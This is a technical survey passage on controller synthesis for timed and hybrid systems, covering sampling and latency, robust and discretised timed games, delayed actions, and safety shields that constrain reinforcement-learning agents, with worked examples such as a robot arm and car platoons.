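An engineer can leave these calculations to a game solver by adding the computer's timing to the model, which remains an ordinary timed game. One extra clock measures the time since the last sample, and the controller may choose only when this clock equals P. An extra location represents a command in transit. The guard on the edge leaving this location sets the shortest latency, and the location's invariant sets the longest.

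### How fast is fast enough?

Any decision period up to 3 − d works for the arm. Some plants have no such period, even though a controller wins the timed game and doesn't cheat by stopping the clock. Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin (2002), in *A comparison of control problems for timed and hybrid systems*, constructed a plant whose controller has to act at times such as

0, 1/2, 1, 1¼, 2, 2⅛, 3, 3 1/16, …

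Time continues forever in this sequence, so the rules against infinitely many actions in a finite time don't exclude it. But the gap after each whole number is half the previous one, so it eventually becomes shorter than the computer's period, however short that period is.

Synthesis for a known sampling period avoids the problem and is well understood. It is harder when the engineer has not yet bought the computer and wants to know whether any sampling rate would work. Cassez and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, even for timed automata. The engineer can still try shorter and shorter periods until one works, but if none does, the search never ends.

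### Almost as soon as possible

*Almost ASAP Semantics*, by De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, lets the designer model the controller without considering the computer, then work out how fast the computer has to be. ASAP stands for "as soon as possible", the usual idealisation in which a controller takes every action the instant it becomes available.

In the running example, a controller sends a request to a plant every time unit and answers the plant's reply immediately. The plant can fail once α time units have passed since the last request. With ideal timing, the controller keeps the plant safe for both α = 1 and α = 2. A sufficiently fast computer can run this controller safely when α = 2, but no computer can when α = 1, because there is no slack for delays.

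The almost-ASAP semantics distinguishes such cases with a single parameter Δ, which loosens the controller's behaviour in three ways:

- Guards widen by Δ at both ends. If an action requires 2 ≤ x ≤ 5, the controller may take it when 2 − Δ ≤ x ≤ 5 + Δ.
- The controller may notice an event up to Δ after it happens.
- An action becomes compulsory only after the controller has spent more than Δ in its current location and the guard has held for more than Δ.

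The plant's automaton does not change. The designer checks that no behaviour of the loosened controller can lead the plant into a bad state. A larger Δ only adds behaviours, so a controller that is safe for one value of Δ is safe for every smaller value. A faster computer therefore never makes such a controller unsafe, although De Wulf and colleagues point out that faster is not always better in other settings, such as scheduling.

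To connect Δ with hardware, they consider a deliberately simple program that repeats the same round for ever. It reads the clock, collects new events, evaluates the guards with that clock reading, takes at most one available edge and starts again. Let Δ_L be the longest time a round can take and Δ_P the time between clock ticks. If

3Δ_L + 4Δ_P < Δ,

then the almost-ASAP semantics allows everything that the program can do. A safety proof for Δ therefore also covers the program. De Wulf and colleagues also prove a version of the result for clocks that drift.

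The coefficients come from adding up the ways in which the program can act too late. Suppose a guard requires x ≤ b.

1. The program widens the guard by Δ_L + Δ_P, rounded up to a whole number of ticks. Otherwise it might miss a guard that holds only briefly between two rounds. This adds less than Δ_L + 2Δ_P.
2. Rounding the current time down to a tick adds up to Δ_P.
3. The program's value for x can differ from an ideal clock by another Δ_L + Δ_P, partly because it records a reset as if it had happened at the start of the round.
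4. The program may act up to Δ_L after reading the clock.

A controller for the robot arm that brakes as soon as it detects the trip may detect it Δ late and take another Δ to send the command. The command can therefore come as late as x = 2Δ, and the largest safe Δ is 1.5. If the clock ticks every 0.01 time units, a round may last up to about 0.48.

A calculation for this particular program allows rounds about twice as long as the general condition does, because the general condition has to cover every controller. The curtain may trip just after the program has checked it, so one round can pass before the program detects the trip, a second while it processes the trip and a third before it brakes. These three rounds must fit into 3 time units, so each can last at most 1 time unit.

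A later paper by De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, *Systematic Implementation of Real-Time Models*, translates the loosened semantics into ordinary timed automata. The tools HyTech and UPPAAL can then check a controller, and another program generates code from the verified model. De Wulf's thesis, *From Timed Models to Timed Implementations* (2006), applied the method to an industrial audio protocol and generated code for Lego Mindstorms bricks. It also describes a water tank whose controller is correct only if it reacts instantly, so no real controller can keep the tank safe.

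### Strategies that tolerate errors

The almost-ASAP method checks an existing controller. To synthesise one that tolerates timing errors, researchers model the errors as an opponent's moves in the game. In *Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (Barbot, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2024), the controller announces a delay and an edge, and the opponent then lengthens or shortens the delay by up to δ. The controller may announce an edge only if the edge's guard holds for every delay the opponent could choose. A controller for the arm would have to plan its brake command for x = 3 − δ at the latest.

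The controller in that work must visit certain locations infinitely often, and the problem is to decide whether it can do so for some δ > 0. A controller that repeats a cycle of actions may drift a little each time until the accumulated error makes it miss a guard. The algorithm therefore looks for a cycle in the region graph on which the controller can always correct the deviation and return close to where it started.

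Earlier researchers showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete, like checking whether a timed automaton can reach a location. Barbot and colleagues prove that it stays in PSPACE when some edges require an exact clock value, such as x = 2, and the controller can take those edges without error. Such edges can represent components with very reliable clocks. But the opponent in their model only disturbs delays, whereas the robot arm also faces a person who chooses when to walk in.

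*A Parametric Counterexample Refinement Approach for Robust Timed Specifications* (2012) describes how to handle timing errors and an active environment together. The method adds one clock and one action to the game automaton, so each controller command takes several steps and the environment can interfere with its timing. An ordinary timed-game algorithm then finds a strategy that tolerates the errors, and the construction is sound.

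It also matters whether the tolerance has a fixed minimum. *Timed Parity Games* (2008) compares *limit-robust* strategies, in which every move tolerates some error, with *bounded-robust* ones, in which every move tolerates at least a given amount. In some games the controller can win with a limit-robust strategy but with no bounded-robust one, however small the bound. A strategy whose tolerance shrinks towards zero would be of little practical use, because every computer has some fixed inaccuracy.

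The problem is harder in *priced* timed games, where the controller has to reach a goal at the lowest cost. Even with exact timing, no algorithm can decide in general whether an optimal strategy exists for games with three or more clocks. *Revisiting Robustness in Priced Timed Games* (2015) shows that with timing errors the optimal-cost problem is undecidable for five clocks, and gives an algorithm for games with one clock, a fixed error bound and no cycles of negative cost. An engineer who needs both robustness and low cost may have to settle for a safe strategy with a reasonably low cost.

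### Letting time advance in whole ticks

Since a digital controller acts at ticks, one option is to let the whole model advance in ticks. A solver then needs no zones and can examine states one at a time, because each clock has only finitely many values up to the largest constant in the model. This does not change the answer to a reachability question if all guards are *closed*, meaning that they use ≤ and ≥ but not < or >. An open guard such as 0 < x < 1 can change the answer, because no whole number satisfies it.

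In games, the same simplification can give wrong answers even with closed guards. Jensen, Larsen and Srba, in *Real-Time Strategy Synthesis for Timed-Arc Petri Net Games via Discretization*, prove this with small examples. Their models are Petri nets whose tokens have ages, but one of the examples also works as a timed automaton with two clocks:

| From | Action | Player | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
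| Start | go | environment | none | y := 0 | Choice |
| Choice | early | controller | x = 0 | none | Safe |
| Choice | late | controller | x ≥ 1 | none | Safe |
| Choice | fail | controller | none | none | Bad |

*Choice* has the invariant y ≤ 0, so no time can pass there and the controller must act at once. If time advances in whole ticks, the controller always wins, because it can take *early* when the environment goes at x = 0 and *late* when the environment goes at x = 1 or later. In dense time, the environment can wait for 0.5 time units and then go. Neither *early* nor *late* is available then, so the controller has to take *fail*.

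The discrete model is wrong here because it lets the environment act only at the controller's ticks. Halving the tick would expose the problem in this example, because the solver would then check time 0.5. The sampled robot-arm model avoids the mistake by restricting only the controller to ticks, so a person can still trip the curtain at any moment.

The error can also go the other way. In another example, the controller wins in dense time by acting after a delay between 0 and 1, but it loses when it can act only at whole ticks, because the environment can reach the bad state if the delay is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

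Jensen and colleagues also identify a class of games for which the answer to the safety question is the same under both kinds of time. All guards must be closed, and the controller must be *urgent*, meaning it either reacts to an event immediately or waits for the next event. Its edges may not test how much time has passed, which rules out the counterexample above, where early and late both test x.

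The proof first shows that if the environment can win in dense time, it can also win in whole ticks. The environment's winning plan is a finite tree of moves, because every branch reaches a bad state after finitely many steps. The delays in this plan must satisfy a set of non-strict inequalities, each comparing the difference between two moments with a whole number. Whenever such a system has a solution in real numbers, it also has one in whole numbers, which a shortest-path algorithm can find, so the environment can use whole-tick delays instead. Conversely, a controller that can handle arbitrary delays can also handle delays restricted to whole ticks.

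An arm controller that brakes as soon as the curtain trips is urgent. This theorem gives no assurance for a controller that waits until x = 1.5 to brake, because that controller is not urgent.

Discretisation can make synthesis much faster where it is sound. Jensen and colleagues built their algorithm into the tool TAPAAL and compared it with UPPAAL TIGA on a hard-disk scheduler that has to serve every read request before a deadline. With 3 streams of requests and 3 disk tracks, TAPAAL found a strategy in 2.2 seconds and UPPAAL TIGA in 886 seconds. With 4 tracks, TAPAAL took 16.5 seconds, while UPPAAL TIGA did not finish within an hour.

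Larger constants reduce the discrete solver's advantage, because it has to step through more clock values. In a scheduling benchmark with 2 processes of 10 tasks each, when task times were at most 5, TAPAAL solved all 100 instances with a median time of 63 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for UPPAAL TIGA. When the limit rose to 20, TAPAAL solved 80 instances and UPPAAL TIGA solved 90. Choosing a finer tick for accuracy also makes the constants larger.

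### Commands still on their way

When the latency is longer than the decision period, a controller may send several commands before the first takes effect. Larsen and Zimmermann study timed games in which the controller can only schedule actions, which happen after a fixed delay whatever has changed in the meantime. Sensor delay has the same effect as actuator delay, so an engineer can treat both as delayed action.

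The example is a conveyor belt that carries a box past a start position, a drill, a painting station and a piston. The box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each. The controller must kick the box off the belt only at the piston, and a kick takes effect either 13 or 22 seconds after the controller schedules it.

The box reaches the piston 16 to 20 seconds after arriving at the drill and leaves it at 24 seconds at the earliest. It is therefore certain to be at the piston between 20 and 24 seconds, so a kick scheduled on arrival at the drill with the 22-second delay succeeds. If the box might spend as little as 6 seconds at each station, it could reach the piston as late as 20 seconds after arriving at the drill or leave it as early as 18. No kick scheduled on arrival at the drill would then be certain to succeed, and Larsen and Zimmermann report that no other strategy works either.

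In general, no algorithm can decide whether the controller wins such a game if the number of pending actions has no limit, because the pending actions can serve as unlimited memory. This holds even with one clock, one possible delay and an environment that never acts. In the proof, every action has a delay of 1 time unit, and the controller stores two whole numbers as the counts of pending Z and O actions. Whenever one of these actions happens, the controller schedules it again, so each one happens once per time unit.

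The controller adds 1 to the first number by scheduling an extra Z, and subtracts 1 by leaving out one Z when it reschedules the list. A marker at the end of the list lets it check whether any Z is left. A machine that can do this with two numbers can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary computation ends. This construction requires dense time because the controller has to fit any number of actions into a single time unit.

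Limiting the number of pending actions turns the game into an ordinary timed game. Each possible pending action gets its own clock, which measures the time since the controller scheduled the action. The locations record which actions are pending, in what order and with what delays. When a clock reaches its action's delay, the action must happen, and the solver treats it as an environment move because the controller can no longer stop it.

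If k is the limit, a the number of different actions and t the number of possible delays, this construction multiplies the number of locations by at most

(k + 1)ᵏ · (a + 1)ᵏ · (t + 1)ᵏ.

The new game can be exponentially larger than the original, and solving a timed game can take exponential time, so the whole procedure takes doubly exponential time. Larsen and Zimmermann leave open whether a faster method exists. Their only lower bound is EXPTIME-hardness, which already holds for ordinary timed games.

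Many real controllers automatically keep the number of pending commands within a limit because they cannot send commands arbitrarily fast. On the conveyor belt, at least 8 seconds must pass between two scheduled kicks and no delay exceeds 22 seconds, so the paper's formula gives a limit of ⌈22/8⌉ + 1 = 4 pending kicks. With one action and two delays, the bound above allows for an 810,000-fold increase in locations, along with four more clocks. Most of these locations may be unreachable, and a solver that searches forwards would never build the unreachable ones, but the paper reports no experiments showing how large such games become in practice.

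The sampled arm needs much less because the controller has nothing left to decide after the first brake command. A single pending action is enough, and the solver needs only one extra clock to measure that action's latency.

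## How can a synthesised strategy constrain a learned agent?

The most permissive strategy for the robot arm lets the controller choose when to brake, up to x = 3. A trained policy can base this choice on something the timed automaton does not describe, such as whether camera images suggest that the arm can finish its current weld before stopping. If a small program between the policy and the arm enforces the strategy's limits, every run of the combined system is also a run of the model under the most permissive strategy, so the synthesis proof covers it.

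The program that enforces the strategy is called a shield. The proof treats the policy as a black box, so it holds for a network of any size, even early in training when the policy's choices are almost random. But like every synthesis proof, it depends on the plant model.

The shield must also identify the plant's current state correctly. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software in which a function translates each observation into a state of the abstract model. An error in that function can let a dangerous action through even if the synthesis was correct.

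### Building a shield from a specification and an abstraction

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, first synthesised a permissive strategy and then let an agent learn which of the strategy's moves earned the most reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, point out that this method does not work with function approximators such as neural networks. They separated the shield from the learner and computed it from two automata, one for the safety specification and one for a coarse abstraction of the plant.

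One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if a valve is open. The agent operates the valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

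Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states, in which the environment chooses the next water level and the controller chooses the valve setting. The solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it means at least three seconds without inflow.

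Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible for the given abstraction. It blocks an action only if some plant that fits the abstraction could then violate the specification, whatever the agent did afterwards. A coarser abstraction fits more plants, so the shield generally blocks more actions.

If the water level changes in a way that the abstraction excludes, perhaps because a pipe has burst, the game moves to a state that counts as won for the controller. This is reasonable for synthesis, since no controller can be correct for a plant that behaves arbitrarily. But every action is acceptable in a won game, so the shield no longer blocks anything, even though something has gone wrong. A real installation needs an alarm or an emergency procedure for this state.

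A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and a *post-shield* checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, while the post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training.

If a post-shield replaces an action during training, the learning algorithm needs a reward for the action that the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

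- The agent receives a penalty for its proposal. It learns to avoid unsafe proposals without ever carrying one out, but some may remain in the final policy.
- The agent receives the reward that the replacement earned. It then has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, since they all lead to safe actions.

The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

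A shielded plant is mathematically just another plant to learn on, so the usual convergence proofs for learning algorithms still apply. This requires that the learner can observe the shield's state and that the rule for replacing actions doesn't change over time.

One test case was the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent was a deep network that received only screen images, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations of its two rules and did not change the agent's performance. In the other test cases, which included two grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank, the shielded agents often learned faster than the unshielded ones. The shields in these cases took 2 seconds or less to compute.

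### Timed post-shields

The temporal logic in that work measures time in steps, so it cannot express a deadline at an arbitrary real-valued time. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) instead constructed shields, including post-shields, from timed automata. In one of their examples, an unknown system, which could be a learned agent, sends commands to a light switch, and the light, once on, must stay on for at least 1 and at most 5 time units.

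1. A *monitor* follows the agent's commands and enters an error location if the agent violates the specification.
2. A second monitor does the same for the commands that the shield passes on to the light.
3. A *control automaton* lists the shield's options. Before the agent makes an error, the shield may only copy the agent's commands. After an error, it may send any command at any time.
4. Together, the three automata form a timed game. UPPAAL TIGA searches for a strategy that keeps the second monitor out of its error location.
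5. The shield consists of this game, restricted to the moves that the strategy allows.

If the agent switches the light off after 2.7 time units, the shield passes the command on. If the agent tries to switch it off after 0.4, the shield keeps the light on and switches it off itself at some point between 1 and 5.

The agent can also fail by doing nothing, which is harder to handle. At 5 time units any further delay would violate the specification, so the shield has to act immediately, even though the agent may have been about to send the right command. Bloem and colleagues handle such *last-chance states* by adding a third kind of option to the control automaton, which lets the shield send any command that the specification allows.

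For the robot arm, the last-chance state is Approach with x = 3. If the shield takes over there, it makes no difference to an agent that would have braked at that moment, because braking is the only command. If the arm could also swing away from the person, the shield might brake when a safe agent was about to swing.

Bloem and colleagues prove that the shielded system satisfies the specification whatever the agent does, and that the shield leaves the agent's commands unchanged as long as the agent makes no error and the run does not reach a last-chance state. A strict bound such as x < 3 has no last safe moment, so the engineer would have to give the shield a slightly earlier limit, such as x ≤ 2.9.

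### Handing back control

The basic construction doesn't guarantee that the agent ever regains control after an error, because the shield receives only the agent's outputs. When the shield overrides the agent's early "off" command, the light stays on, but the agent may have reset an internal timer and continued as though the light were off. If the shield then went back to copying commands, it might have to step in again immediately.

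Bloem and colleagues can guarantee recovery if the agent makes a single *transient* error, behaving correctly before and after it, and if a list of *fault models* includes that error. A fault model describes one way the error could have changed the agent's internal state. The agent might have jumped to another location, reset the wrong clock, missed a planned reset or swapped the values of two clocks.

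After an error, the shield tracks all the fault models in parallel and discards those that don't match the agent's later outputs. It hands back control once the remaining models have the same location and clock values as the specification. The engineer can also require recovery within a fixed time T.

This guarantee requires a lot of computation, because covering every fault of a given kind takes an exponential number of models, and each model makes the game larger. If an error could wrongly reset any combination of ten clocks, for instance, there would be 1,023 possibilities. For some specifications, no recovering shield exists. For example, if the system never resets one of its clocks and an error changes that clock's value, the shield's and the agent's values for the clock can never match again.

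The assumption of a single error doesn't suit neural networks well, since a network that handles a situation wrongly once will probably do so again. But many learned policies don't need the guarantee. A policy that chooses each action from the latest observation alone has no internal timer that could be wrong, so the shield can return to copying its commands once the plant is in a suitable state. If an error falls outside the fault models, the shield may keep control indefinitely, but the specification still holds because safety doesn't depend on those models.

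### Timed pre-shields

In a timed system, a list of safe actions must also specify whether the agent may wait. For example, at x = 3 the robot arm's pre-shield offers only "brake".

The list of available actions can change even if only time passes. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, action a is available when 1 < x < 5 and 2 < y < 5, and action b when 4 < x < 8 and 3 < y < 6. Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, the agent's options change as follows.

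| Time elapsed | Available actions |
|---|---|
| up to 1 | none |
| between 1 and 3 | a |
| between 3 and 4 | a, b |
| between 4 and 5 | b |
| from 5 | none |

The pre-shield calculates these intervals from zones and updates the list at each boundary. Before a boundary, it checks whether any later interval has an available action. If none does, it removes waiting from the list, and the agent has to act immediately.

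Unlike a post-shield, a pre-shield therefore depends on the agent to respond in time. An agent that is still computing is in effect waiting, even if waiting is no longer an allowed action. If the policy needs 0.2 time units to answer, an instruction to brake at x = 3 produces a command at x = 3.2. A post-shield can send the command itself if it is fast enough, as a later section discusses.

### Cars in a platoon

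Bloem and colleagues tested timed post-shields on simulated platoons of 2 to 10 cars. The leading car accelerated and braked at random, and a single neural network controlled all the followers, which had a top speed of 20 m/s. At every time unit, the network chose an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² for each follower, so with n followers it had 3ⁿ combinations to choose from.

The agent earned up to 1 point per step for keeping the cars close together. It lost a point if two cars were 5 metres or less apart, or 200 metres or more. Each run lasted 2,000 time units or until a crash. UPPAAL TIGA computed the local shields from an existing cruise-control model. The researchers tested each platoon without a shield, with a shield only after training, and with a shield during and after training.

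| Cars | Crashes, no shield | Mean run time, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield after training | Reward, shield throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 1,133 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,989 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 2,000 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 1,908 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 544 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

No shielded platoon crashed, while the unshielded ten-car agent crashed in 983 of its 1,000 runs, or 98%. The paper's text gives 1,000 runs per platoon, but the caption of its results table gives 10,000, which doesn't fit the reported run times. With 10,000 runs, the 9,017 without a crash would have lasted the full 2,000 time units, so the mean would be at least 1,803, which is higher than the paper reports.

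The number of crashes doesn't rise steadily with the number of cars. Bloem and colleagues trained a separate agent for each platoon size, and some agents were much better than others. The six-car agent had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but by the calculation from the first section, its true crash rate could still be almost 1 in 200.

Agents took risks because the leader chose its accelerations at random, so the risks seldom led to a penalty. If a time unit is one second, a leader at top speed needs ten consecutive choices of −2 m/s² to stop. With three accelerations to choose from, the probability of that sequence is 1 in 59,049. The shield keeps enough distance for this case too.

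The reward totals sometimes overstate the shield's benefit, because an agent stops collecting points when a crash ends the run. Dividing the mean reward by the mean run time corrects for this. The ten-car agent earned 0.31 points per time unit without a shield and 0.30 with one added after training, so almost all of its apparent gain came from longer runs. The shield cut the rate by about a third for the two-car agent (from 0.66 to 0.46) and the four-car agent (from 0.54 to 0.34), but barely reduced it for the six- and eight-car agents.

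### Shielding during training

In the platoon results, agents that trained with the shield surprisingly earned 22% to 44% less than agents that received it only after training (last column). Brorholt and colleagues found the opposite in their cruise-control experiment, where one car has to follow another closely without hitting it. An agent that trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, which was 39.2% lower than the 11,371 for an agent that received it afterwards.

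The two groups use similar terms but tested different things. For Brorholt and colleagues, a pre-shield offers only safe actions from the start of training, and a post-shield corrects a policy after training has finished. Bloem and colleagues used a post-shield during training as well, where it replaced unsafe actions that their agents proposed.

| | Platoon | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Shield during training | replaces unsafe choices | offers only safe choices |
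| Learner | deep neural network | UPPAAL Stratego's own learner |
| Controlled cars | all the followers at once | one |
| Effect of shielding in training | reward 22–44% lower | cost 39.2% lower |

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* warns that replacing actions during training can distort what the agent learns. If several unsafe proposals all lead to the same safe action, the agent has the same experience each time and learns little about how the proposals differ. An agent that is offered only safe actions avoids this problem. Brorholt and colleagues attribute their result to the conflict between policy and shield. An agent trained without the shield may have learned a plan that relies on unsafe actions and stops working when the shield blocks them.

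The length of the training runs may also have mattered in the platoon experiment. Without a shield, each crash ended the run, and the next run started from new random positions and speeds. With a shield, every run lasted the full 2,000 time units, so the agent may have seen fewer different situations. Chance could also have contributed, since the quality of the agents varied so much. However, the effect had the same direction for all five platoon sizes. Bloem and colleagues ask for more experiments.

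Replacing an agent's unsafe actions can work better than offering it only safe ones. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared such methods on common benchmarks, and replacement performed better than both masking, which removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices, and projection, which changes an unsafe action into a similar safe one.

Shields may help most when an agent has little experience to learn from. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied probabilistic shields for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. On small datasets, the shielded agents performed better, and even their average over the worst 1% of outcomes was better than the unshielded agents' overall average. With more data, both kinds of agent found near-optimal policies, so the shield did not hurt performance.

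An agent that learns on a physical machine needs the shield during training, because without it the agent would cause accidents as it learned. In a simulator, an engineer can train one policy with the shield and another without it, then keep the better one, since the same shield protects either policy in deployment.

### Synthesise first, then optimise

UPPAAL Stratego combines the two stages in one tool. Users can name strategies, compare them and use them in later queries (David, Jensen and colleagues, *Uppaal Stratego*, 2015). *SOS* (2019) describes the standard sequence for a model with random behaviour.

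1. The tool ignores the probabilities. Anything that can happen is now a possible move of the environment, and the model becomes a timed game.
2. UPPAAL TIGA solves the game and returns a safe strategy that may allow several actions in a state.
3. The tool applies this strategy to the original model, with its probabilities restored.
4. Reinforcement learning searches among the remaining behaviours for one with a low expected cost.

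The learner first chooses randomly among the permitted actions, then improves its choices using simulated runs. The safety strategy doesn't use the probabilities, so errors in them can make the final controller perform worse but can't make it unsafe, as long as the model includes everything that can happen.

The robot arm example shows what the second stage adds. Suppose the current weld finishes at a time uniformly distributed between 0 and 4 time units after the trip, and braking before it finishes spoils it. Braking at once spoils every weld, while always waiting for the weld to finish spoils none but brakes too late in a quarter of cases. The best safe strategy is to brake when the weld finishes or at x = 3, whichever comes first, which spoils one weld in four. The learner can discover this strategy from simulations without any risk of choosing the one that always waits.

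How much an agent gains from learning depends on how much freedom the safe strategy leaves it. In a worked example from UPPAAL's documentation, a commuter can travel by car, bicycle or train and must arrive within 60 minutes. A strategy learned purely for speed takes 15.4 minutes on average, but it meets the limit with a probability of only about 0.94, because the car sometimes gets stuck in traffic. When the tool instead starts from the safe strategy, which guarantees arrival within the limit, and optimises it for speed, the strategy hardly changes because the limit leaves so few options.

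The approach also works for reaching a goal by a deadline. *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) extends UPPAAL TIGA's algorithms with reinforcement learning to find strategies that always reach the goal within a time bound, at close to the lowest expected cost. The paper reports that this was several orders of magnitude better than earlier automated methods. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes shields for continuous plants (see the next section) and passes them to UPPAAL Stratego for learning.

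### The price of an intervention

A shield that interferes as little as possible stays inactive until the agent is about to do something unsafe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can force the system into safe but poor behaviour in dangerous situations. For example, a car that brakes hard at the last safe moment obeys the specification, but slowing down earlier would have saved fuel and been more comfortable for the passengers.

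When several safe replacements exist, the shield can choose the one with the lowest cost. Brorholt and colleagues compared ways of choosing replacements for the cruise controller that had trained without a shield. Their baseline shield picked a safe replacement at random and intervened 13.5 times on average. Minimising cost reduced it by 5.3% but increased interventions by 29.1%. Minimising interventions reduced them by 15.3% but raised the cost by 3.7%. Following the agent's own preferences among the safe actions changed the cost by about 1%. These effects were all much smaller than the 39.2% saving from shielding during training, so most of the loss in this experiment came from the agent's policy rather than poor replacements.

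Shielding can also improve performance. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), the best agent in each of three models (a satellite, a bouncing ball and a pole balanced on a cart) used a shield.

For many systems the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is a matter of degree. A traffic light that causes long queues hasn't violated any safety rule. Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games*, therefore weigh the cost of interfering against the cost of letting the learned controller continue. Their shield minimises

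λ × interference + (1 − λ) × poor performance,

where both terms are long-run averages and λ lies between 0 and 1. The calculation assumes the worst possible controller, but the traffic itself follows known probabilities. An engineer who trusts the learned controller sets λ high, so that the shield seldom overrules it.

They tested such shields on a neural network that controlled two junctions in a traffic simulator. The shield's only input was the length of the queue in each direction, capped at a maximum, and its goal was to balance the queues. It took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the network. For most values of λ, it changed far fewer than 10% of the network's commands.

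When λ was very small, the shield interfered so often that traffic got worse, because its simple rule managed traffic less well than the trained network did. At 0.5 and above, the shield did not interfere. At λ = 0.4, it reduced waiting times even for the kind of traffic on which the network had trained. The gains were larger in simulated rush-hour traffic, for which the network had not trained. However, Avni and colleagues assume no particular relationship between the abstraction and the real plant, so the calculated scores guarantee nothing about real waiting times.

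### Goals as well as safety

A safety shield doesn't ensure that the agent achieves its goal. One of the traffic controllers in that study worked well for about half of a simulation and then kept the light on the main road red. No cars collided, so an ordinary safety shield would not have intervened. The quantitative shield got traffic moving again by changing 20 commands in total, because the growing queue increased the penalty for not intervening. The specification did not require that every direction eventually get a green light, so the result is encouraging but does not prove that the shield guarantees this.

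A deadline can turn many goals into safety requirements, as it did for stopping the robot arm. *CommonUppRoad* (2024) considers an agent that has to cover a distance d within a time τ and can move slowly to save energy or quickly by using more. A state counts as unsafe if the agent would arrive late even by moving fast from then on, and the shield makes the agent speed up before it reaches such a state. The agent is then certain to arrive in time, and it can learn how to use any spare time to save energy.

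When a goal has no deadline, the shield has no last moment at which to intervene, and there is generally no most permissive strategy for it to enforce. Wen and colleagues show that a permissive strategy always exists for finite games, but it need not be unique and may exclude winning behaviour that the agent would have preferred. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses shields that preserve goals without deadlines. GR(1) specifications require the system to reach its goals again and again, provided that the environment keeps meeting certain conditions.

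## What happens when the controlled system moves continuously?

Regions and zones work because all clocks advance at the same rate, but speeds, temperatures and voltages have no common rate. A heated room warms quickly at first and then more slowly, and a car's speed can rise, fall or stay the same. A *hybrid system* combines such continuous change, usually described by differential equations, with discrete jumps, such as a valve closing or a ball hitting the ground.

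### Why clocks are a special case

*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) examined how far timed automata can be extended towards continuously moving systems before the algorithms stop working. The variables in the extended automata may change at any rate within a fixed interval. In a water tank, for example, the level falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second with the valve in one position, and rises at 1 to 3 with the valve in the other.

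An algorithm can still decide which states such a system can reach if the model follows two rules:

- It never compares variables that change at different rates.
- Whenever a variable's rate changes, the variable gets a new value that does not depend on the old one.

The algorithm translates a model with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. But the water tank breaks the rule about new values, because the water level doesn't jump when the valve moves. Most physical quantities break it for the same reason.

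If a model may break either rule, the problem becomes undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues show that adding one stopwatch to a timed automaton is enough. A stopwatch is a clock that the automaton can halt and restart without resetting. Adding one variable with a constant rate other than 1 is also enough if the model may compare it with clocks. As in the proof about unlimited pending commands, the automaton imitates a machine that computes with two counters. A halted stopwatch can serve as memory because it keeps its value while the clocks advance. Synthesis is no easier, since checking a system is the same as solving a game in which the controller has no choices.

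Some useful models meet the conditions for decidability. Clement, Perrin-Gilbert and Schlehuber, in *Layered controller synthesis for dynamic multi-agent systems*, plan the movements of nine cars on a small road network. Each car has a stopwatch that measures its progress along its path and stops while the car waits. The automaton starts and stops the watch only at exactly known values, so resetting the watch to that same value each time would change nothing, and the problem stays decidable.

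This works because the model is crude, with cars that have only two speeds and stop instantly. A further stage corrects the plan for limited acceleration, but the combined computation is too slow to run in real time. Clement and colleagues therefore train a neural network on the resulting plans and use it to drive the cars, without a formal guarantee.

### A grid over the state space

For general hybrid systems, synthesis tools replace the plant with a finite abstraction. The usual one is a grid that divides the state space into boxes, or *cells*. The controller acts once per decision period. For cells C and C′ and an action a, the abstraction has a transition

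C —a→ C′

if the plant can start from some state in C, under action a, and be in some state of C′ one period later.

The rest is a finite safety game. The algorithm starts with S₀, the set of cells that contain only safe states, and repeats

Sₙ₊₁ = the cells in Sₙ with at least one action whose transitions all lead into Sₙ

until nothing changes. This is the same greatest fixed point as in a timed safety game, with cells in place of zones. In each remaining cell, the shield permits every action whose transitions all stay within the final set.

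The robot arm illustrates the grid's drawbacks. Suppose its speed s is at most 3 and the brakes remove 1.5 per time unit, so a stop from top speed takes 2 time units. The controller decides every 0.5 time units, so each period of braking lowers the speed by 0.75. One cell contains only speed 0, and the others divide the speeds above 0 into equal intervals that include their upper limits. The clock x stays exact to keep the example small.

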